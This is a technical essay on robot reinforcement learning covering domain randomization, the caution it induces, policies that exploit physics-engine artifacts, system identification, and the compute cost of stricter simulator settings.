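A robot pushing off from a level floor can accelerate horizontally at no more than μg without slipping, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose μ varies between 0.3 and 1.2 from episode to episode, as in mjlab's example, and the policy can't tell which value it faces. If the robot must never slip, it has to stay below 0.3 · 9.81 = 2.9 m/s² on every floor, though a floor with μ = 0.8 would allow 7.8 m/s². On that floor, it would take 2.6 seconds to cover ten metres from rest instead of 1.6.

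How cautious a policy becomes depends on what training maximizes. Let the reward equal the acceleration a if the feet hold, and zero if they slip. The feet hold whenever μ is at least a/g, so with uniform draws the average reward is

a · (1.2 − a/g) / 0.9

This is largest at a = 0.6g, or 5.9 m/s², where the robot slips in a third of the draws.

The opposite extreme is to maximize the reward in the worst draw. An intermediate choice is to maximize the mean reward over the worst fraction ε of draws, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. This is the ordinary average when ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε shrinks. For this robot, the acceleration that maximizes it is g(0.9ε + 0.3)/2, but never less than 0.3g.

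| What training maximizes | Chosen acceleration | Draws in which the robot slips | Acceleration given up on a floor with μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all draws | 5.9 m/s² | 33% | 25% |
| Mean of the worst half | 3.7 m/s² | 8% | 53% |
| Worst draw | 2.9 m/s² | None | 63% |

Most projects maximize average reward, which can still produce a cautious policy. If each slip loses 5.9 points instead of scoring zero, the average is also highest at 2.9 m/s². A walking robot that falls usually loses the rest of the episode's reward, which can have the same effect.

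The emphasis on bad draws also makes randomization a stronger defense. Take the earlier trick that earns 100 points where the artifact works and 10 elsewhere, against 60 for honest behavior. If it fails in a fraction q of the draws, smaller than ε, its mean over the worst fraction is

(10q + 100(ε − q)) / ε

The trick scores higher than honest behavior only if q, the fraction of draws in which it fails, is below 4ε/9, where ε is the fraction of worst draws that training averages over. Training on the ordinary average drops the trick only if it fails in at least four draws out of nine, but training on the mean of the worst tenth drops it if it fails in 4.5 percent of draws. None of these objectives removes an artifact that works in every draw.

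In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged hopper by drawing 240 simulators in each iteration and running one episode in each simulator. After the first 100 iterations, they updated the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. They used all the episodes before that because starting with only the worst ones made learning unstable.

| Training | Average return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
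|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 | 3,272 |
| Random simulators, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 | 3,604 |
| Worst 10 percent of episodes | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 | 3,396 |
| Worst 5 percent of episodes | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 | 3,083 |

Training on the worst tenth of episodes instead of all of them lowered the average return by 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing further to the worst twentieth lowered even the 10th percentile.

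The policy trained in the fixed simulator did worse than the policy trained in random simulators even at the 90th percentile, so randomization didn't reduce performance here. One reason may be that the hopper's friction coefficient never fell below 1.5, which gave it plenty of grip in every draw. Caution arises when different draws require different behavior. In tests on a simulated ball-balancing robot and a simulated cart with a pole, Muratore and colleagues found that EPOpt lowered performance at the nominal parameter values but improved it in hard conditions such as low friction.

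### Robot experiments from 2018 to 2022

The best-known measurements of this performance loss come from older physics engines and much smaller training runs than current ones, so their speeds and success rates don't show what robots can do today. The comparisons within each experiment are still useful.

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot in the Bullet simulator. They tested the controllers in simulators that each changed one parameter, such as the body's inertia. Controllers trained with randomization had more consistent returns across these simulators, but a lower average return. Those trained without it had higher peak returns, but their returns could drop a lot when the inertia changed. Randomization also narrowed the gap between simulated and real returns, and the controllers that performed best on the real robot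 were trained with it.

The lower average is surprising, because randomized training is meant to raise the average. Part of the explanation may be that training varied all the parameters at once and added random pushes, so the policies gave up some performance to handle conditions that the test didn't include. Randomized training is also a harder learning problem, and the policies may not have reached the best compromise.

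Randomization did not make up for a bad motor model. Controllers trained with random pushes in the original simulator still did poorly on the Minitaur, and only a better model of the motors and delays fixed this. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a November 2026 review, describes this as the limit of randomization on legged hardware.

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found that another four-legged robot, the Laikago, didn't need randomization. Policies trained with fixed parameters walked, trotted and paced on the real robot. In simulation, the trotting policies stayed upright with about 9 kilograms of extra mass or a delay of 17 milliseconds. The trotting policy they tested on the real robot handled 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds. The robot's own delay was typically under 4 milliseconds, so the policies already had a wide margin.

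Adding randomization cut the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, in simulation and on the robot. It also added little robustness. Among pacing policies that couldn't observe the body's velocity, randomization raised the tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds but cut the tolerable extra mass from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. These policies fell on the real robot whether or not they were trained with randomization, because they couldn't control sideways drift without velocity readings. A good design therefore didn't need randomization, which wasn't enough to make up for a bad one. Xie and colleagues expected a larger gap for running and jumping, which they did not test.

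In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018), a simulated arm had to open a cabinet drawer while the cabinet's sideways position varied. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the policy learned to open the drawer. As the standard deviation increased toward 10 centimetres, the policies still reached for the handle but didn't open the drawer. When the position varied along all three axes, policies trained with a standard deviation above 2 centimetres didn't even learn to reach the handle.

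Chebotar and colleagues call the policies that only reached the handle conservative. But those policies could observe the handle's position, so their case differs from that of the robot that can't tell which floor it is on. All the policies trained for 200 iterations, and the task with the wider range may have needed more. Some wide ranges also contain impossible tasks. In a second task, swinging a peg on a rope into a hole, some draws produced a peg too big for the hole or a rope too short to reach it.

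Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used two joints of an industrial arm to reach a point and stay there. They randomized delay, motor response and sensor noise, and trained under two limits on joint speed, but ran all the tests under the lower one. Each score is the negative of the summed distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better.

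| Training | Speed limit in training | Score in simulation | Score on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | 57° per second | −72.0 | −142.5 |
| Everything randomized | 57° per second | −96.0 | −109.1 |
| Fixed simulator | 20° per second | −79.1 | −129.1 |
| Everything randomized | 20° per second | −158.7 | −197.2 |

Randomization lowered the simulated score and improved the real one at the higher joint speed limit, but the same ranges made both scores much worse at the lower limit. Josifovski and colleagues attribute this to exploration, which became much harder when they lowered the joint speed without changing the randomization ranges. Each row is the best of five training runs, and the researchers didn't establish whether the differences on the real arm were statistically significant.

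Lost reward therefore has at least two causes, which need different remedies. The compromise itself would reduce reward even with perfect training, and a randomized task is also harder to learn.

In one recent case, randomization did not reduce speed. When Jenelten and colleagues trained their bicycle robot without randomization or noise, it rode slightly slower in simulation than with them, at 2.6 metres per second, and survived about as often. On the real trail bike, the controller trained without them vibrated strongly and fell at once. The simulated comparison used a single random seed, so the small difference in speed may be chance, but there was no sign that randomization made the controller more cautious.

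### The dispute over current practice

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that teams once used randomization to cope with small differences between models, but that "this strategy has fallen out of practice" because too much randomization makes policies conservative. They say more rigorous system identification and state estimation have replaced it. Most of them work at Apptronik, which builds the Apollo humanoid, so they know industrial practice first-hand. But their June paper is a short position paper about a different problem, and it offers no survey to support the remark.

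Other papers from 2026 contradict it. *FADA*, also from June 2026, calls randomization "now standard" for humanoid walking and whole-body control, but agrees that broad ranges often make policies too conservative. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) call randomization the most widely adopted method for transfer, even though they propose replacing it with random torques from a neural network. Isaac Lab and mjlab include tools for randomization.

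Individual projects also randomize physics parameters. *AdaptManip* (2026) randomizes a humanoid's mass, ground friction and motor gains, and the mass and friction of the box it carries. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds random joint friction for the Atlas R1 because its ankles stick. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the robot's added mass from −1 to 5 kilograms to allow for extra equipment.

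Very wide randomization of quantities that a team can measure seems to have lost favor. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) describes its randomization as "moderate", with small changes to mass and friction. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (October 2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first and then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. A 2025 study of the four-legged robot Spot, which Morgenstein and colleagues cite as a success for system identification, still randomized ground friction, body mass and terrain.

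### Reward that was never available

Some of the reward lost under randomization may have come from the exploit itself. If a policy earned 100 points with the help of free energy from the floor, the defense is meant to remove the points that energy earned. Comparing scores in the original engine can't show whether the policy lost points because it stopped exploiting the simulator or because it became more cautious.

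To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a corrected engine and a third policy trained in that engine with the parameters fixed at their actual values. All scores in this invented example use those values.

| Policy | Score in the original engine | Score in the corrected engine |
|---|---|---|
| Original engine, fixed parameters | 100 | 55 |
| Original engine, random parameters | 75 | 72 |
| Corrected engine, fixed parameters | Not needed | 80 |

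In the original engine, randomization seems to lower the score by 25 points. But a policy trained for the corrected engine reaches only 80, so if its training went well, about 20 of the original 100 points were available only by exploiting the original engine's errors. In the corrected engine, caution lowers the score by 80 − 72 = 8 points. Without this third policy for comparison, randomization would appear to have no downside there, because the only other policy relied on an exploit that no longer works and learned no alternative.

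Tests on a real robot can serve the same purpose. The Laikago's loss of 0.2 metres per second was real, because the policy without randomization ran faster on the robot too. In Josifovski and colleagues' first comparison, randomization lost 24 points in simulation but gained 33 on the arm, so the extra simulated reward didn't exist in reality. The policy had earned it by relying on the fixed simulator's joints, which reached any commanded speed instantly, rather than on a contact artifact. In the second comparison, randomization lost 80 points in simulation and 68 on the arm, so most of that loss was real.

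### Choosing narrower ranges

The simplest remedy is to randomize only the parameters that matter. In their robustness tests, Xie and colleagues increased one disturbance at a time until the robot fell. An engineer can identify the parameters that matter by comparing these limits with what the real robot is likely to meet. If a policy fails at 17 milliseconds of delay and the robot has 4, delay can stay fixed. For a robot with more delay, Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, and the new policy tolerated 32.

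Narrower ranges can bring an exploit back. In the earlier example with two stacked blocks, sampling friction between 0.4 and 1.3 removed the trick's advantage, but sampling between 0.4 and 1.0 didn't. An engineer who knows that the real coefficient is below 1.0 has a good reason to narrow the range, but doing so restores that advantage. Varying the engine's time step could compensate for the narrower range without making the controller much more cautious, since a sound gait should barely change between time steps of 1 and 2 milliseconds.

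Measurements can also set the ranges. If a team narrows the friction coefficient to between 0.7 and 0.9, the robot that must never slip can accelerate at 6.9 m/s² instead of 2.9. Chebotar and colleagues automated this with a method they named SimOpt:

1. Train a policy on the current distribution of parameters.
2. Run it a few times on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in simulators with many different draws, and measure how far each simulated motion is from the recorded one.
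4. Shift the distribution toward the draws that matched best, but only by a limited amount, and repeat.

Each round used three real runs. After two rounds, one arm swung the peg into the hole in 18 of 20 attempts, and another arm opened the drawer in all 20 attempts after one round.

SimOpt guards against exploitation better than measurements made once at the start, because it collects data wherever the current policy goes. If a policy relies on an impossible contact, the real motion will measurably differ from the simulated motion. But adjusting the parameters can't remove this mismatch if the artifact appears at every sampled parameter setting. A good match also doesn't guarantee correct parameters. Chebotar and colleagues found, for instance, that more damping could compensate for overly compliant joints.

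Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted eight parameters for joint friction and motor limits. They compared the distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and actions in simulation and on the robot, since small errors make individual simulated runs drift from the recorded ones. After one round of fitting and retraining, Spot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second, and it could run with all four feet off the ground at times.

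This is strong evidence that a better model allows bolder behavior, but the researchers did not test a policy that randomized the eight numbers instead, so it doesn't show how identification compares with randomization. They still randomized friction (0.3 to 1.0 for static friction), body mass and terrain, and the resulting policy recovered from slips on soapy plexiglass. Combining the two methods makes sense because a robot's knees change little from day to day, while the ground it walks on varies.

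*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared fitting parameters to measurements with randomizing them. The "real" system was a simulated pendulum whose mass and length differed from the initial guess. Without any measurements, the policy scored −771, where closer to zero is better. Fitting the two values to ten recorded runs raised the score to −344. Randomizing by 50 percent around the fitted values lowered scores by 165 to 198 points, depending on the number of recorded runs. Randomizing over a wide range that included the true values, without measurements, gave a score of −749.

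A single policy trained on the whole range was mediocre on any particular pendulum. But all the policies trained for 75,000 steps, which may have been too few for the widest ranges. The training simulator could also match the target exactly, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves something out, as real contact models do.

Fitting parameters to recorded motion can also hide an artifact. If an engine's contacts creep, fitting may produce a friction coefficient that is too high, which cancels the creep in the recorded motion but may not cancel it when the policy moves differently. Morgenstein and colleagues note that parameters fitted in one simulator may not carry over to another because the solvers differ. They propose training a policy in an idealized simulator and then training a second policy to imitate its motion in a carefully validated simulator,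 as they did for Apollo with Isaac Lab and MuJoCo. A motion that depends on an error in the first simulator should be hard to reproduce in the second, unless both share the error, but they report no test of this.

Adaptation can also continue after deployment. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) adjust a learned model of the robot's motion, and with it the policy, to conditions outside the original ranges. Their tests on two-legged robots included a load of 80 percent of the robot's weight and an oily floor. This avoids preparing for every extreme in advance, but it relies on the learned model as a simulator, which a policy may also exploit.

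### Widening the ranges gradually

If the randomized task is too hard to learn, training can start with an easier version. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization does this by widening a parameter's range only when the policy performs well at the edge of that range. *HuMBLE* keeps the ground flat for the first half of its teacher policy's training, so that the robot learns the style of the human motions before it encounters rough terrain.

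Josifovski and colleagues took a policy from the fixed simulator and trained it further with one randomized parameter at a time. After training at the higher speed limit, it scored between −113 and −133 on the real arm, depending on the order of the parameters, and beat the policy from the fixed simulator in every case. At the lower limit, where full randomization had failed badly, it scored between −115 and −135. Adding the parameters cumulatively was less reliable, and in three of six orders the result at the higher limit was worse than with no randomization.

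Widening the parameter ranges gradually doesn't remove the compromise. A robot that can't tell floors apart and must never slip on one with μ = 0.3 is still limited to an acceleration of 2.9 m/s², however it was trained. Exploits also work most reliably when training starts with a single set of simulator parameters, so the policy may learn one thoroughly before the ranges are wide enough to make the exploit fail.

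### Policies that infer the parameters

A policy with memory can compromise less, because it can use its past observations and actions to work out which conditions it faces and adjust. With the friction coefficient drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 1.2, a robot that knew its value could accelerate at 7.4 m/s² on average without ever slipping. The best fixed acceleration earned an average reward of only 3.9.

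A real policy gains less than this because it must first estimate the coefficient. If a foot holds while the robot accelerates at 3 m/s², the policy learns only that μ is above 0.31. To find μ more precisely, it has to push until a foot begins to slip, which risks a fall, and the floor may change a few steps later. Memory also had mixed results in the earlier evidence. It helped with the puck and OpenAI's hand but usually hurt performance in Valassakis and colleagues' short tasks.

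Memory doesn't replace randomization, because training in only one simulator doesn't reward a policy for telling simulators apart. Xie and colleagues make this point about walking policies with memory, which need varied terrain in training. They add that the variation can be in the surroundings rather than in the robot.

### Whether memory can reveal an available artifact

A policy could use the same ability to detect when an artifact is available. This is likely when the artifact works in some draws but not others, its availability stays the same throughout an episode, and something the policy observes depends on that availability. Parameter randomization with one draw per episode often meets the first two conditions.

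A policy can find out by trying the trick. In the earlier example, where every attempt cost 5 points whether or not the trick worked, that paid off if the trick worked in more than one eighth of the draws. It may not even need to try. Suppose free energy appears only when the robot is light. A light robot sags less on its legs, so a policy could recognize it while standing still. With perfect recognition at no cost, its average would be

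100p + 60(1 − p)

where p is the fraction of draws in which the artifact works. This is above 60 for any p greater than zero, so randomization would no longer discourage the trick at all.

A policy's behavior on a real robot depends on how it detects whether an exploit will work. If it tries the exploit and sees it fail, it can fall back on a legitimate way of doing the task, and the damage is limited to one failed attempt. If it instead learned in simulation that the exploit works on light robots, it will try the exploit on a light real robot, where it can't work, possibly in every episode. A policy with memory can therefore look robust across all the random draws in simulation and still fail on the real robot.

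None of the experiments above tested for this behavior, but there are two ways to do so. The first is to switch the artifact off mid-episode while leaving the physical parameters unchanged. A policy that relies on its memory of the artifact being available should keep trying to exploit it for a while and lose reward. The second is to train a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the artifact is available, as OpenAI did for the size of the cube. A correct prediction would show only that the memory contains this information, not that the policy uses it, so the switching test would give stronger evidence.

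Training can use the same idea by keeping friction and mass fixed for the whole episode while changing the contact constants or the engine's time step at a few random moments. Memory then remains useful for the physical parameters, but the result of an early test of the artifact soon goes out of date. The policy could test again, but each new attempt reduces its reward.

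## The compute cost of each defense

Stricter solver settings increase the compute needed for each simulated second, while randomization mostly increases the number of simulated seconds a policy needs. These increases multiply, so a team that wants both defenses should estimate them together.

### Cost per simulated second

In each update, the engine detects collisions once and then makes k passes of the contact solver. There are 1/h updates in a simulated second, so

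cost per simulated second = (1/h) · (D + k · P)

where D is the cost of collision detection and P is the cost of one solver pass. The table uses invented units, with D = 3 and P = 0.25.

| Setting | Time step | Iterations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 ms | 4 | 800 |
| Four times the iterations | 5 ms | 16 | 1,400 |
| A step four times smaller | 1.25 ms | 4 | 3,200 |
| Both | 1.25 ms | 16 | 5,600 |

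Quadrupling the solver iterations increases computation by only 75 percent, because collision detection accounts for three quarters of the work at the original settings. Cutting the time step to a quarter quadruples the computation, because each step also repeats collision detection. By this formula, going from 200 to 500 updates per second, as Jenelten and colleagues did for their bicycle robot, takes 2.5 times as much computation.

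Extra passes can also use compute without helping. In the stress test in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, PhysX threw the can about as often with 40 passes as with 11, though the increase would more than double the compute per step in the units above. Repairing the faulty threshold adds no passes.

### Small steps with one pass each

An engine can shorten its steps without running collision detection in each one. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that detects collisions once per animation frame, divides the frame into n substeps, and makes one solver pass in each. By the formula, this takes the same compute as one large step with n iterations. Sixteen substeps within a 5-millisecond step would take 1,400 units, compared with 10,400 if the engine repeated collision detection in each.

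Their solver was extended position-based dynamics (XPBD), which corrects positions directly and treats each constraint separately. The table gives the computing time per frame.

| Test | One step, many iterations | As many substeps, one iteration each |
|---|---|---|
| Draped cloth, 30 | 12.4 ms, visible stretching | 13.5 ms, much less stretching |
| Beam fixed at one end, 100 | 4 ms, collapses to the ground | 6 ms, supports itself |
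| Chain holding a heavy weight, 100 | 4 ms, joints pull apart | 6 ms, stiff and stable |

The substeps took 9 to 50 percent longer, but the extra time doesn't explain the chain result, because the chain still stretched with 500 iterations, which took 17 milliseconds.

In a harder test, the researchers hung a 100-tonne load from a chain of one-kilogram particles. The error was 322.1 metres with 100 iterations and 3.2 metres with 100 substeps. The chain was about 20 centimetres long, so even the smaller error was far too large for the result to be usable.

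A simplified calculation gives the same factor of 100. Suppose that gravity adds an overlap of g · h² to a resting contact in each step, and that each solver pass leaves a fraction r of the overlap. If the solver starts from zero force each time, the depth settles at

depth = g · h² · rᵏ / (1 − rᵏ)

When convergence is very slow, r is close to 1 and the depth is roughly g · h² / (k · (1 − r)). Running 100 passes instead of one divides the depth by 100, while making the step 100 times smaller divides it by 10,000.

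Substeps give a smaller depth than iterations when convergence is slow, but a larger one when it is fast. With h = 5 milliseconds and r = 0.9 (the factor for the heavy block in the earlier stack), the depth is 0.19 millimetres with eight iterations and 0.035 millimetres with eight substeps. At r = 0.5 (the factor for equal blocks), it is 0.001 millimetres with eight iterations and 0.004 millimetres with eight substeps.

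So substeps are the better use of compute for solvers that handle constraints locally, such as Gauss–Seidel and Jacobi methods, in scenes where those solvers converge slowly. They help less with Newton's method, which usually needs few iterations. The benefit also has a limit for local solvers. In *XPBI* (2024), which simulates materials that deform permanently, one iteration per step was not the best choice. Once the steps were small enough, shrinking them further increased the total number of iterations, because every step needs at least one.

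Macklin and colleagues describe other limits. Errors in damping and other velocity-dependent forces shrink only in proportion to the time step h, and very small position changes can be lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. Shorter substeps also push overlapping bodies apart faster, so the researchers capped the separation speed. Detecting collisions once per frame can miss a contact when a body changes direction within the frame. They reduced this risk by preparing contacts for all shapes within a set distance of each other, but a policy with fast, strong motors might still exploit missed contacts.

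Several engines now use substeps, including PhysX in its Temporal Gauss–Seidel solver. Erin Catto, who wrote the game physics engine Box2D, chose a substepping solver for its third version after comparing eight solvers in 2024. Catto explains that the engine can store each contact point relative to the two bodies and update the gap between them in each substep with little computation. MuJoCo's users more often keep Newton's method and limit its iterations. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) report in *LocoMuJoCo* that, for the Unitree G1 humanoid, mjlab's walking task allows ten iterations and MuJoCo Playground's allows three.

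### Measured costs

Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, measured how simulation speed depends on the time step for a robot with two inflatable arms. They modeled each soft joint in MuJoCo as a row of rigid disks and varied the step from 0.1 to 10 milliseconds and the number of disks from 2 to 64. The fastest simulation ran at 350 times real time on one processor thread.

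Training used 5-millisecond time steps and five disks. Steps of 10 milliseconds often worked but occasionally caused numerical problems when many contacts were active. With fewer than five disks, the model was too inaccurate for the robot to lift boxes easily. The chosen settings ran at 65 times real time on one thread and about 550 times real time on sixteen, an 8.5-fold increase.

Most of the learning took about 15 million actions at 20 per second, which is 208 hours of simulated time. With a 5-millisecond step, the simulator runs at 550 times real time, so this takes 23 minutes. If each step takes equally long to compute, a 1-millisecond step would increase that to almost two hours. The trained policy lifted the box in 22 of 25 attempts on the real robot, so the 5-millisecond step was accurate enough for this task. A robot that hits the ground hard may need smaller steps.

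The compute needed to simulate collisions depends heavily on the engine. Al-Hafez and colleagues simulated the G1 with full self-collision and then with contacts only between the feet and the floor, which reduced the number of shape pairs from 502 to 14. The reduction made MJX 4.9 to 9.4 times faster but changed the speed of MuJoCo Warp, the newer GPU version, by less than 5 percent. MuJoCo Warp discards distant pairs early, whereas in MJX the contact work grows with the number of possible contacts, as *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) explains. Removing a collision pair also lets the two parts pass through each other, which a policy may exploit.

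A more exact solver can require much more compute than extra iterations do. *Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that computes joint and contact forces together without softening the contacts. On the small two-legged BDX robot, it produced 240,000 samples per second, compared with 580,000 for XPBD and 6.1 million for MuJoCo Warp. Its typical error in the contact equations was over 200 times smaller than MuJoCo Warp's, but in the worst tenth of steps its error was about half of MuJoCo Warp's.

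Policies trained in Kamino walked on the real BDX about as well as earlier ones trained in PhysX, so the extra accuracy brought no visible improvement for this robot. The accuracy was more useful for an animated Iron Man figure with many closed loops of linked parts, which Kamino simulated at a step of 5 milliseconds. MuJoCo Warp and XPBD needed steps of 0.2 milliseconds, or 25 times as many steps. Ostrich also does more work per step in return for much longer steps.

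Changing even one contact setting can double planning time. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025), simulated feet slipped, so the researchers made friction harder relative to the normal force. This increased the time for one iteration of their motion planner from about 10 to 20 milliseconds.

None of these experiments compares the same policy trained at several time steps or iteration counts, so they don't show how strict the solver settings need to be. Published settings don't show this either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, an October 2026 survey, reports that Isaac Lab's paper gives no time step or iteration count for any task.

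A slower simulator lengthens training less than proportionally, because updating the policy also takes time. If simulation accounts for 40 percent of training time and then takes four times as long, training takes 2.2 times as long.

### Extra experience for randomization

Randomization adds little computation to each step. Al-Hafez and colleagues measured mjlab at 393,000 actions per second with 8,192 simulated robots, no randomization and a simple integrator. With its usual randomization and integrator, it reached 313,000, or 20 percent less. With 1,024 robots, the slowdown was 28 percent. The integrator accounts for part of both slowdowns.

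The extra experience needed with randomization can take far more compute. According to Andrychowicz and colleagues, OpenAI's block-turning policy needed 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3, which lengthened training from 1.5 to 50 hours on eight GPUs and 6,144 processor cores. If simulation had taken all of that time, a time step one quarter as long would have raised the 50 hours to 200.

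That 33-fold increase comes from one difficult task in 2018 and doesn't apply to randomization in general. Handa and colleagues trained DeXtreme's robot hand for 32 hours on eight GPUs with manually chosen randomization ranges, which gave it 42 years of simulated experience. Training with automatically chosen ranges took 2.5 days on the same hardware. Handa and colleagues don't report a training time without randomization.

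Current projects can use much less compute. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a humanoid policy to imitate 40 recorded motions in about 50 minutes on one GPU, using 35 days of simulated experience. They randomized friction and the position of the center of mass, but most of the variation was in sensor errors and random pushes. Training with a wider range of masses and motor properties might have taken longer.

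Randomization may also require a policy with memory. On OpenAI's real robot hand, a policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 3.5 for one without. In simulation without randomization, both learned equally fast and performed equally well, so the need for memory came from the randomization. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which trains robot hands from a single human demonstration, also combines a policy with memory with randomized physics.

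Choosing the ranges takes staff time as well, from days to months in the experiments described earlier.

### Training coarsely and checking finely

Training at coarse settings and using strict ones only for checking takes the least compute. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful episodes with a smaller time step, tighter tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding behavior that no longer succeeds.

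Suppose training takes a million simulated seconds at 800 units of compute each. Checking 1,000 seconds at the strictest setting in the compute table, which takes 5,600 units per simulated second, adds 0.7 percent to the total. Training entirely at that setting would take seven times as much compute as coarse training.

If the team checks for exploits only at the end of training, it may find one after the policy's whole behavior has come to depend on it. Discarding the policy then wastes the run, and a new run at the same settings may find the same exploit. Ten checks spread over training would still add only 7 percent to the compute cost. If one fails, the team can return to the last saved policy that passed and change the engine before continuing. The checks should be closed-loop reruns.

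Another option is to refine the settings for only the last part of training. Using the strictest setting for the last tenth takes 1.6 times as much compute in total as coarse training. By then the policy may have settled on an exploit and may rarely try anything else. Many projects also make the updates smaller as training goes on. In *DexMimicAnything* (2026), which trains robot hands to imitate human demonstrations, the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00003. A policy that loses its exploit near the end of such a schedule has little opportunity to learn the task properly.

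Starting the refinement earlier reduces this risk. *DexMimicAnything* gradually increases random forces and some sensor disturbances from iteration 2,000 to 12,000 of 40,000, so 70 percent of training runs at full difficulty. An engineer could shorten the time step on the same schedule, but this would take more compute.

A team could also run some of the parallel simulations at strict settings from the beginning. If a tenth of the episodes are strict and the earlier 100-point trick fails in all of them, it still averages 91 points, compared with 60 for honest behavior. At least four ninths of the episodes must be strict to remove the trick's advantage, and that share requires 3.7 times as much compute as coarse training. A smaller share is still useful as a warning, because a growing gap between strict and coarse scores can reveal the exploit while the policy is still exploring.

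Adaptive stepping, as in DiffMJX, uses extra computation only where the estimated error is high. If a tenth of the simulated time needs steps four times smaller, the total computation rises from 800 to 1,040 units, ignoring the work of estimating the error. A policy can still learn early in training to exploit an artifact that the estimate misses, because the artifact is present from the first episode. Checks at a small fixed step are therefore worthwhile here too. They are also worthwhile for a fast learned simulator such as PaletteSim, but there they should use a conventional engine.
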